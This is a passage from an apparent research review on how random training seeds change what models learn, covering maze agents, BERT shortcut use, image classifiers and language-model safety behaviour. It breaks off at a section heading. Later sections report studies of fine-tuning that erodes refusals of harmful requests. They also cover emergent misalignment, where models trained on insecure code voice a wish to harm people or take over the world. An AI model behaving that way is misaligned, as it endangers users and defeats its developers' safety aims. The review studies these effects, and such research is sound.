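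Qin and colleagues measured this instability by the average absolute change in out-of-distribution accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints. A run whose accuracy alternates between 20% and 80% scores 60 points, while one that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints scores less than 1. The stable runs in their mixed-data experiments always finished with accuracy near 0% or 100%, so they had settled on one rule.

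The training data determined how likely each outcome was. Besides the questions, the models were trained on statements that they only had to repeat. Some of these contained a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which encourages the hierarchical rule. Without such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned that rule. When 90% of the statements had this structure and 10% had a simpler one, some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and others kept fluctuating.

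The variety of sentence structures also affected what models learned. When all the statements had a clause in the middle, models that saw fewer than 5 structures memorised them without learning a general rule. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50, models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

Some of the difference between seeds at the end of training may depend on when training stopped. If two runs both switch back and forth between the linear and hierarchical rules, one may follow the linear rule at its last checkpoint while the other follows the hierarchical rule. Testing several late checkpoints from each run would reveal this, because results would vary about as much within each run as between runs.

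In later work, seeds still disagreed after longer training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models from 80 seeds per condition on the same task for 600,000 steps. When 90% of the statements encouraged the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the out-of-distribution test. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. The six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied. Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so their results do not show when the runs diverged.

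Runs can also learn the same rule at very different times. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), small GPT-style models began to learn a rule anywhere from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps into training when the task was close to the limit of what they could learn. On an easier version, the runs learned it at nearly the same time. If a researcher stops every run after 10,000 steps, seeds may differ only because some runs would have learned the rule later.

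How researchers summarise checkpoints affects what they find. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes tests of competing language rules during pretraining, and counts a rule as having emerged if accuracy, averaged over three neighbouring checkpoints, reaches 80% at any point. This filters out brief spikes, but a run that alternated between 0% and 100% would never qualify, because its three-checkpoint averages would be 33% and 67%. The study used three seeds and did not allow more to be added once the results were known, which prevents researchers from adding seeds until they get the answer they want.

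### Following a maze agent through training

Reinforcement-learning agents can also change goals during a training run. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent learning to reach cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top left region and passed through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

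Elliott and colleagues explain these stages with a theory that treats training as a trade-off between regret and complexity. In its simplest form, the theory favours the policy with the smallest value of

nG + λ log n

where n is the number of episodes of experience, G is the policy's average regret, and λ measures its complexity. Suppose that going to the corner has 0.05 more regret per episode than going to the cheese, but that its λ is lower by 2. The corner policy is then favoured until n reaches about 215, and the cheese policy after that. If the cheese is always in the corner, the two policies have equal regret and the simpler one remains favoured however long training lasts.

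The theory describes an idealised form of learning, which the usual training algorithm may not follow exactly. In this experiment, regret during training also fell sharply at each change of stage, so ordinary training scores would have been enough to detect a change. Qin and colleagues' language models are stronger evidence that a preference can change while in-distribution performance stays flat.

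No known study tracks how reinforcement-learning agents' proxy preferences change between checkpoints across many seeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported proxy returns averaged over seeds rather than for each run over time. The yellow-line mazes would be a practical place to start, since testing 20 checkpoints from each of 100 agents on 1,000 levels would take 2 million episodes, compared with more than 10 million in the original study. The results would show whether the agents that preferred a green line and those that preferred a yellow gem differed from early in training, diverged later, or were still switching between the two preferences when training stopped.

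## Retrained classifiers that agree on the test set and differ beyond it

Classifiers, which assign a label to a text or an image, usually take less computation to retrain than game agents, and researchers noticed large differences between seeds in classifiers several years before they did in game agents. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reviews three studies from 2018 that used small artificial tasks. In one, 50 runs of the same network all scored above 99% on new in-distribution examples, but their scores on the most variable out-of-distribution test ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. Another study trained 100 runs of each of six network types on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while for others the rule varied between runs. In the third, most of 5,000 networks failed to combine what they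 had learned in new ways, but a small number were good at it.

The designers of these tasks deliberately left certain examples out of the training data. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether models trained with different seeds also differ when the training data are ordinary sentences.

### One hundred BERT models and a word-overlap shortcut

McCoy and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by current standards. BERT is first pretrained on a large amount of text, which gives it a general knowledge of language, and then fine-tuned for a particular task on labelled examples. They fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. The runs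 differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small output layer that chooses the label.

On 9,815 new pairs from MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, a spread only slightly wider than test-set noise would produce. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526.

The models could have reached these scores partly by answering "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", which use the same words but swap the subject and the object. McCoy and colleagues tested this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs built around the word-overlap shortcut and two related ones. A shortcut gives the right answer for some of the pairs and the wrong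 answer for others, which are the distinguishing situations. Guessing would score 50%, since the only possible answers are "implied" and "not implied".

The table shows the models' accuracy on the five kinds of pair where the word-overlap shortcut fails. The example sentences are new but follow the patterns in HANS.

| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot. / The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
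| Prepositional phrase | The nurse behind the pilot saw the cooks. / The cooks saw the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The nurses called the pilot who the cooks saw. / The pilot called the cooks. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | The cooks saw the nurse and the pilots. / The nurse saw the pilots. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The cooks were helped by the pilots. / The cooks helped the pilots. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

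Test noise can't explain the range for swapped pairs. Even with only 100 pairs, the standard error would be at most 5 points, whereas the standard deviation between runs was 17 points. The seed affected how often a model followed the shortcut, but it did not split the models into those that had learned the grammar and those that hadn't. The average accuracy of 19% is far below chance, so a typical model mostly followed the shortcut, and even the best model got a third of these pairs wrong.

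All 100 models failed on the passive pairs, so a test using only those pairs would have made the seeds look alike. As with the yellow-line agents, seeds that agreed in one distinguishing situation disagreed in another.

The models were fairly consistent in five of the six main HANS categories. Where a shortcut gave the right answer, every model scored at least 93% overall. Where the other two shortcuts gave the wrong answer, scores ranged from 1% to 14% for one and from 3% to 24% for the other. The models sometimes differed more on particular types of sentence pair within a category. For example, the category with the 3–24% range includes pairs such as "Unless the nurses sang, the pilots left" and "The nurses sang", on which accuracy ranged from 14% to 70%.

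A model could also do better on swapped pairs because it answers "not implied" more readily, without any better grasp of grammar. It would then lose accuracy on pairs where the answer is "implied". Accuracy on those pairs was high, so a large effect is unlikely, but many of them may be too easy to reveal a small one. The easiest check would use a group of "implied" pairs with joined nouns, on which accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%. If the models that did best on swapped pairs did worst on these, a general tendency to answer "not implied" would be part of the explanation. Other researchers can check this because McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 models.

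MNLI itself contains some pairs where the shortcut fails. One of the 526 pairs that every model got wrong swaps the names of two animals in a sentence and keeps most of the other words. Such pairs seem too rare to affect the overall score much. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues describes the same situation for agents.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that training has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and that training favours none of them over the others. Small differences in starting weights and data order would then determine which one a run reaches. As remedies, they suggest models with stronger inductive biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They also expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated with new seeds. A later project called MultiBERTs repeated it in this way.

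### Stress tests for models with equal scores

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that underspecification, where many models fit the training task equally well, extends well beyond language. To detect it, they retrain a model while changing only details that should not matter, such as the seed, and compare the resulting models on stress tests. They describe three kinds of test:

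- A stratified test measures performance separately for different groups in the data, such as patients of different ages.
- A shifted test uses data from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs.
- A contrastive test changes one aspect of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should.

Moving the cheese while leaving the rest of a maze unchanged is a contrastive test of an agent. Such tests are particularly useful for identifying a proxy, because little besides the altered feature could have caused a change in the agent's behaviour.

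A simple model of an epidemic shows how equally good fits can lead to different predictions. Let β be the number of people an infected person would infect per day if nobody were immune, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.1 with β = 0.2 and D = 10, and also with β = 0.35 and D = 4, so early case counts cannot distinguish the two pairs. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast from such a model depended on where the fitting procedure started.

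In their genetic example, D'Amour and colleagues predicted the pressure inside a person's eye. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so any variant in a cluster can stand in for the one that affects the pressure. The researchers built 1,000 predictors by choosing different variants from the same clusters. They fitted these to data from people of British ancestry and also tested them on people of other ancestries, among whom the variants may occur together less reliably. The rank correlation between a predictor's errors in the two groups was only 0.135. A researcher who chose the best predictor for the first group would therefore learn very little about which was best for the second. These predictors differed in their inputs rather than their seeds, so the result does not measure seed variation, but the situation resembles the yellow-line mazes, where either of two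 colour channels was enough to find the line in training.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple network mathematically. Its first layer keeps its random starting weights, and training changes only the last layer. Two such networks with different seeds have almost the same error on ordinary data. But a shift in the inputs chosen to increase one network's error as much as possible increases the other's much less. A stress test designed to expose one model's weaknesses may therefore miss another's, even if both were trained the same way.

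A shortcut can also cause failures without any underspecification. If using it improves the score on the training domain, better training will push every seed towards it. When all the seeds use the shortcut, as with the passive pairs, it is hard to tell whether the shortcut improved the score or was just easier to learn. When equally accurate seeds differ, at least one of them relies on the shortcut less without losing ordinary accuracy. Choosing the best seed can then help, although in the BERT experiment the best seed was still wrong on a third of the swapped pairs.

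The examples in the journal version (2022) come from computer vision, medical imaging, language, health records and genetics. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, behaviour in deployment can vary between training runs even after developers have dealt with better-known problems such as poorly chosen training data. More recent results fit this account. For instance, the speech recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues studied in 2026 scored nearly the same on familiar recordings but differed by several points on unfamiliar ones.

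### Vision models that split into two groups

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to decide whether two objects in an image were identical. They trained each network on one of four kinds of object (squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of real things) and tested it on all four. Their best networks started from CLIP, a model pretrained to match 400 million images with their captions.

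One recipe fine-tuned a vision transformer, a type of image network, on squiggles. Its median accuracy over five seeds was 99.6% on new squiggles and between 96.7% and 99.1% on the three unfamiliar kinds of object, but one seed did substantially worse on all three. In another recipe, which fine-tuned an older type of network on handwritten characters, two of the five seeds did substantially worse on all three. No other recipe had a clear gap between seeds on all three unfamiliar kinds.

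The median doesn't reflect this, since it would be the same whether the weakest seed scored 96% or 50%. The true frequency of bad runs is very uncertain, because one bad run in five is compatible with any rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

Tartaglini and colleagues say that the order of the training data was the only source of randomness, because every run began with the same pretrained weights. If so, data order alone can determine whether a network learns to compare objects in general. But they also added a new output layer to each network, and such layers usually start with random weights, so differences in those weights may also have contributed.

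The two recipes whose seeds split also generalised best. Other recipes did worse, with less variation between seeds. For example, a transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes had a median accuracy of 50% on squiggles, no better than guessing. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that a recipe teaches the intended rule.

The coloured shapes also allowed a shortcut, because two different shapes in the training set always differed in colour, texture and outline, so comparing colours was enough. A transformer trained from scratch scored 92.9% on new coloured shapes but only 62.6% on grey silhouettes. When two objects shared only their colour, it classified them as the same 86% of the time. With CLIP pretraining, this fell to 12%. When two objects shared colour and texture and differed only in outline, the pretrained network still classified them as the same 89% of the time. Fine-tuning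 on grey silhouettes reduced that to 2%. These figures are medians over five seeds, so they describe the training methods better than they describe any individual network. Pretraining made the network rely less on colour alone, but removing colour and texture from the training images did much more to make it compare outlines.

### Image models that hardly vary

The best evidence that seeds often make little difference comes from Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models on pictures from several sources and tested them on a held-out source. In the PACS collection, for example, a model learns to recognise seven kinds of object from cartoons, photographs and sketches, and is then tested on the same kinds of object in works of art.

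To measure the effect of the seed, they trained seven of the models three times on each of four collections. On PACS, the standard deviation of out-of-distribution accuracy was between 0.08 and 1.32 points, and they conclude that the seed has a negligible effect on their results. This is reasonable because they were comparing pretrained models, and the differences between models were much larger than the variation between seeds. The best of the seven on PACS averaged 93.5% and the worst 82.8%.

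The seed mattered somewhat more on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, where the standard deviation over three runs reached 2.05 points. That means the best and worst runs were about 4 points apart. On PACS and VLCS, the three older networks (ResNets) varied more than the four newer ones. This was not true on the other two collections, and a standard deviation from three runs is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion about architecture.

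Three runs of one recipe can easily miss an occasional failure, since all three will succeed about half the time even if one run in five fails. But Naganuma and colleagues report 28 combinations of model and collection, with three runs each, for a total of 84. If one run in five had failed as badly as some of the same-different networks did, about 17 of the 84 would have failed, and the standard deviations would have been much larger. Such splits are therefore not a general feature of fine-tuned image models.

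### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from what the tests measure. Naganuma and colleagues report accuracy averaged over many kinds of image, and any two particular rules would give the same answer on most of them. For example, a network can recognise a painted dog from its outline, ears or legs. Averaging the BERT results in the same way would hide most of the variation. The standard deviation between the 100 models was 12 points in the HANS category where the word-overlap shortcut fails, but it would be only about 2 to 3 points over all six categories, assuming that gains in one category do not offset losses in another. Models can therefore differ greatly in how often they use a particular shortcut even when the spread in their average accuracy is only 2 points.

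Pretraining probably matters too, but it does not guarantee that seeds will agree. Seeds diverged for the BERT models and in two of the same-different recipes, even though all of these networks started from pretrained weights. Naganuma and colleagues tested only pretrained models for seed effects, so their results don't show how much pretraining contributed to the low variation.

The fine-tuning settings may also have helped keep the runs similar. For the seed comparison, Naganuma and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, the lowest of the eight they tried elsewhere. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. With small steps, the three runs may have stayed close to the pretrained weights they all started from, which would limit how far they could diverge. Repeating the comparison at a higher learning rate would test this.

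An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the training pictures in PACS so that, for example, the background colour always predicts the object. Researchers could fine-tune a strongly pretrained network and a weakly pretrained one, each with 20 seeds with this shortcut and 20 without it, for a total of 80 runs. They would then change only the background of each test picture and count how often each network's prediction changes. If the shortcut is the main cause of seed variation, the networks trained with it should differ from one another in this count, however they were pretrained. If strong pretraining makes seeds agree, only the weakly pretrained networks should differ much.

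### Shortcuts and goals

A classifier can rely on the wrong feature without pursuing a goal. When BERT labels a swapped pair "implied", it gives one answer and the task ends, so no obstacle could test whether it would find another way to an outcome. An agent's behaviour can provide evidence of a goal. If a mouse goes around a wall to reach a yellow gem, it is doing more than responding to yellow pixels.

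Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation broadly enough to cover some systems that only produce text, as their Gopher example shows. The definition could include a BERT model that follows the word-overlap shortcut, provided that the model could learn to handle swapped sentences with little further training. A score near 0% on these pairs looks more like consistent use of a wrong rule than like confusion, which would give about 50%. But calling the rule a goal doesn't help predict what the classifier will do next, whereas knowing an agent's goal helps predict how it will respond when its usual route is blocked.

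The classifier results are most relevant to an agent's perception. Agent-3472, which preferred the yellow gem to the green line, may have relied on the red colour channel much as a classifier relies on colour. When networks also control movement, those that detect different features can go to different places. The BERT and same-different experiments make it more plausible that seeds will produce such differences in networks larger than those used in the mazes, but they do not estimate how often agents would end up with different goals.

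Reinforcement learning could make the differences either larger or smaller. The 100 BERT models all learned from the same examples, whereas an agent's early choices affect what it encounters later. A mouse that initially goes to the corner will gather more experience of corners, which could strengthen the habit. If the cheese is sometimes elsewhere, the mouse will also miss rewards, which could weaken the habit. Experiments with a fixed training set cannot show which effect is stronger.

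## Retrained language models and their safety behaviour

Like BERT, the language models behind chatbots are pretrained and then fine-tuned, for instance to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Each stage has its own random seed. The 100 BERT models that relied on word overlap to different degrees all came from one pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Repeating pretraining takes much more compute, so researchers have mostly done it with small models.

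### Twenty-five pretraining runs of BERT

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of the training text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Sellam and colleagues then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on each standard language task.

BERT models differed more when they were pretrained from different seeds, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. Two models from the same pretraining run gave the same label to 93.6% of MNLI's sentence pairs on average, while two from different runs agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS pairs where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, agreement was 88.3% within a pretraining run and 81.9% between runs. Sellam and colleagues emphasise that a new pretraining run lowers agreement more on these unfamiliar pairs,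 by 6.4 points rather than 3.5. But models from the same run already disagree more often on HANS, and the proportional increase in disagreement was about 55% on both tests.

Their main example concerns gender bias. They added a small network to each BERT model and trained it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then tested these systems on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations, and measured how strongly each system's gender associations for the occupations correlated with US employment statistics. A correlation of 0 means the associations are unrelated to the statistics, and 1 means they follow them perfectly.

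The systems were about equally accurate (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. This is one of the clearer cases of equally accurate systems behaving differently, although the behaviour is a bias rather than a goal.

Some of that range comes from the added network, which has its own seed. To check how much, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five systems built on each pretrained model. These averages had a spread of 0.11, about twice the 0.05 expected if the pretraining run made no difference. They also trained 25 more systems on each of five pretrained models. One of the five stood out, with a mean correlation of 0.571 compared with 0.368 for the model they tested it against (p = 0.009). They picked this comparison after seeing the results, and five models allow ten comparisons, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

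Differences this large can hide the effect of a remedy. Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining all 25 models on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". This lowered the correlation by 0.16 on average, and the treated models ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Someone comparing one untreated model at 0.2 with an unrelated treated model at 0.3 would conclude that the remedy had made the bias worse. Comparing each model with its own treated version avoids this error.

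Some remedies require training from scratch, which rules out such pairs. Sellam and colleagues therefore developed a test called the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of both the seeds and the test items and recalculates the result each time. They used it to test whether pretraining entirely on the swapped text reduced bias more than adding the text at the end. The p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both the seeds and the occupations, but resampling only the seeds (0.005) or only the occupations (0.053) would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

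### Steady averages and changeable answers

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the exercise with models that generate text, as modern chatbots do. They assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. The models also went through the same learning phases at about the same time and represented grammar and meaning internally in similar ways. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, which van der Wal and colleagues defined as runs with a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean on at least one test. This rule can flag a few runs by chance, but these two were also the only runs whose training error suddenly spiked.

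The individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model with the first seed of the same size using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. At that level, two models would agree about 62% of the time on a question with four equally popular answers. Models this small get many questions wrong, so much of the disagreement may come from guessing, and it is weak evidence that the models differ in anything like values.

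The gender-bias scores also varied considerably, but van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects unreliable benchmarks more than real differences in bias. The same concern applies to Winogender, which covers 60 occupations. Jordan's split-half test could help determine how much of the variation is real in either set of models. Both groups released their models, so other researchers could run the test without any new pretraining.

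In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the set of harmful requests a model refused depended more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe. They studied models of up to 1 billion parameters.

### Harmless fine-tuning and lost refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share each model fulfilled, which they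 call the harmfulness score.

Fine-tuning substantially raised this score for every combination of model and dataset. The size of the increase depended partly on the seed. The score varied most between seeds for the Llama model after four passes through one dataset, where it was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Some of that gap comes from chance, because the models chose their words partly at random when answering. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, the standard error is at most about 2 points, so five identical models could easily differ by 4 or 5 points. The 9-point gap is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. The seed probably affects the score, but usually by less than 9 points. Fraser and colleagues also tested the models with random word choice switched off. Any difference in that test comes from the fine-tuning seed, although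 it might still disappear on a larger set of requests, as most of the accuracy differences between Jordan's classifiers did.

The content of the training data mattered more. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers from the Llama model itself, harmfulness was much lower for both sets of questions.

The study did not control for differences in the models' general ability, and it measured how often they refused requests. Its scoring counts a request as fulfilled if the answer substantially assists, even if the answer is harmless. In one example, the fine-tuned Llama model fulfilled a request for hate speech with an essentially harmless reply, while the Mistral model produced highly toxic text.

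### Biases that come mostly from the pretrained model

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To test for it, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

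Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than other measures such as factual knowledge did, but the researchers consider the variation small. They then also fine-tuned each model on the data originally used for the other. Models with the same pretrained weights had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

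This does not show how much the pretraining *seed* matters, because Itzhak and colleagues used only one pretraining run each of OLMo and T5, and the two models also differ in their text, architecture and size. The outcome is again a bias. The study compares how much it varies with how much ordinary skills vary, but does not select equally skilled models.

Two fine-tuned models can also disagree on ordinary questions while scoring about the same. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned a relative of BERT with five seeds on 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85% and hardly varied between seeds, but two models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

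The main example of hidden disagreement is less convincing. The reported average accuracy on the MRPC task was 90%, but two models were both correct on only 52% of items. If two models are each correct on 90% of items, they must both be correct on at least 80%, so the two figures cannot describe the same predictions. The other tasks still support a weaker version of the claim, but they measure only ordinary skill.

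### A seed effect larger than any change of data

Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their Greek-reasoning model with three seeds, using a much larger base model with 36 billion parameters. The scores spanned 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe they had tested. They had spent weeks building new sets of training examples to improve the score, and retraining with new seeds overturned five of their earlier conclusions. For instance, carefully selecting about 15,600 training examples gave a score of 69.5, while choosing the same number at random gave 69.0. One effect of the recipe held up because they estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

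Ordinary skill clearly differed between the three seeds, so these are not equally able models with different goals. Other behaviour hardly differed. All three models reasoned in Greek, which the original model had not done in any of 1,000 answers, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. The training examples consistently demonstrated Greek reasoning, so chance was unlikely to change the language. The rate of Greek reasoning was also at its maximum in all three models, so the measure could not have shown small differences.

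One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's logic results looks more like a change in tendency than a loss of skill. The models had to label statements as true, false or unknown. In one configuration, a new seed reduced the share of true statements labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other two labels. The model answered "unknown" instead. They interpret this as a shift in its default answer. A BERT model that became more inclined to answer "not implied" would show a similar pattern.

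### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported this in models fine-tuned to write insecure code, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. For example, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned GPT-4o expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. According to Nature Asia, it remains unclear how bad behaviour spreads from one task to others.

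This resembles goal misgeneralisation more closely than a gender bias does. The training data contained no such statements, so training did not determine what the model would say elsewhere. If chance determines this, only some seeds should produce broadly misaligned models.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds and, for comparison, on secure code. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model rated each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. They measured the effect of insecure code as the average rating after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code, which removes any harm that fine-tuning on code does in general.

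Seven models showed no significant effect. The results for the other five were as follows, with an asterisk for statistical significance:

| Model | Parameters | Effect with first seed | Effect with second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
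| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

A significant effect with only one seed does not establish that the two seeds produced different behaviour, though Schreiber and Goldstein describe the last three models as inconsistent on this basis. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger effect with its first seed than Qwen3-235B did, but only the Qwen result was significant, so significance also depends on the precision of the measurements. A direct test of the difference between the two seeds would be more informative. All ten effects in the table are positive, which suggests that the seed changed the strength of the misalignment more than whether it occurred.

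The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If the two seeds were interchangeable, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five about once in 16 times, so this may be chance. But if the seed set the order of the code examples, the second seed may have given all five models an order that encouraged misalignment. Testing more seeds would show which explanation is right.

### Equal skill at different moments

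The two seeds also differed in when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout the 40 steps of fine-tuning and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with the first seed and step 12 with the second. If they had stopped both runs at step 24, only the second model would have been significantly misaligned.

The researchers also measured how much of the insecure-coding skill each model had learned by its last checkpoint without significant misalignment. By that point, Qwen3-235B had reached 96.6% of its eventual skill with the first seed, but only 75.1% with the second. This is the study's best evidence that two runs can be about equally good at the training task yet differ in their wider behaviour. However, it comes from only one pair of runs, and the step at which an effect becomes significant depends partly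 on noise.

On average, models had learned 93% of the skill by their last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore attribute emergent misalignment to training for too long and say that stopping early can prevent it.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules, looking for runs that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples among runs with a similar or lower training error. This is compatible with early stopping, because a model that has learned 93% of a skill still has a slightly higher training error. The result suggests that models that fit the narrow task equally well may not vary much in their broader behaviour.

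Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule instead of the seed, and they searched for better runs in only one task, so they could have missed a rare exception. They could use a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Much of the pattern may therefore already exist in the original model. This agrees with what Itzhak and colleagues found for cognitive biases, and it makes repeating the pretraining more interesting than trying more fine-tuning seeds.

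How researchers measure emergent misalignment also affects how much it seems to vary. Betley and colleagues reported a rate of about 20% on eight questions they had selected for interesting answers but, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out, only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training could quickly make such models well behaved again, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues accounted for response length. A difference between seeds might likewise come from response length or style.

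Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different profiles. They also warn that the usual tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. Of two seeds with the same average rating, one might therefore produce a deceptive model and the other a violent or merely incoherent one. Their comparison covers different models and datasets, so whether seeds differ in this way is still an open question.

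### From answers to goals

None of these studies shows that retrained language models pursue different goals. In most of their tests, the model gives a single answer, which is weak evidence of a goal for the same reason as with classifiers. If a model completes a sentence with a violent threat, for example, that doesn't show it would take any steps to carry out the threat.

Another limitation of the refusal results is that a model that complies may have partly lost its learned habit of refusing, without acquiring a new aim. Fraser and colleagues' training examples contained no safety-related questions, so the fine-tuning rewarded neither refusing nor complying. As with the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the outcome depends on something that this stage of training did not test. Complying is still a failure by the standard of the original model's developers, who wanted it to refuse.

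Emergent misalignment comes closer to goal misgeneralisation because the models express related aims across many unrelated subjects, but an average rating cannot show how consistently they do so. A fall of one point could mean that every answer became slightly worse, or that a tenth of them fell from 10 to 0. Publishing the full distribution of ratings for each seed would help distinguish these cases.

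For a stronger test, researchers would fine-tune one language model with perhaps 20 seeds on tasks where two goals lead to the same actions. They would check that the resulting models were equally competent, then give them longer tasks, with obstacles, where the goals conflict. Repeating the experiment on models from several pretraining runs with the same recipe would show whether differences from pretraining persist through fine-tuning, as early goals often did in the maze agents.

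Evidence on frontier models is even more limited. The closest published example is probably Schreiber and Goldstein's study, whose largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, has 671 billion parameters. But DeepSeek-V3.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and the study used two fine-tuning seeds on a single pretraining run. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model, but found the results hard to compare because outsiders have little control over OpenAI's fine-tuning. The largest set of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention contains ten models with 7 billion parameters each, which its creators had not released.

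## What can be claimed about a trained system

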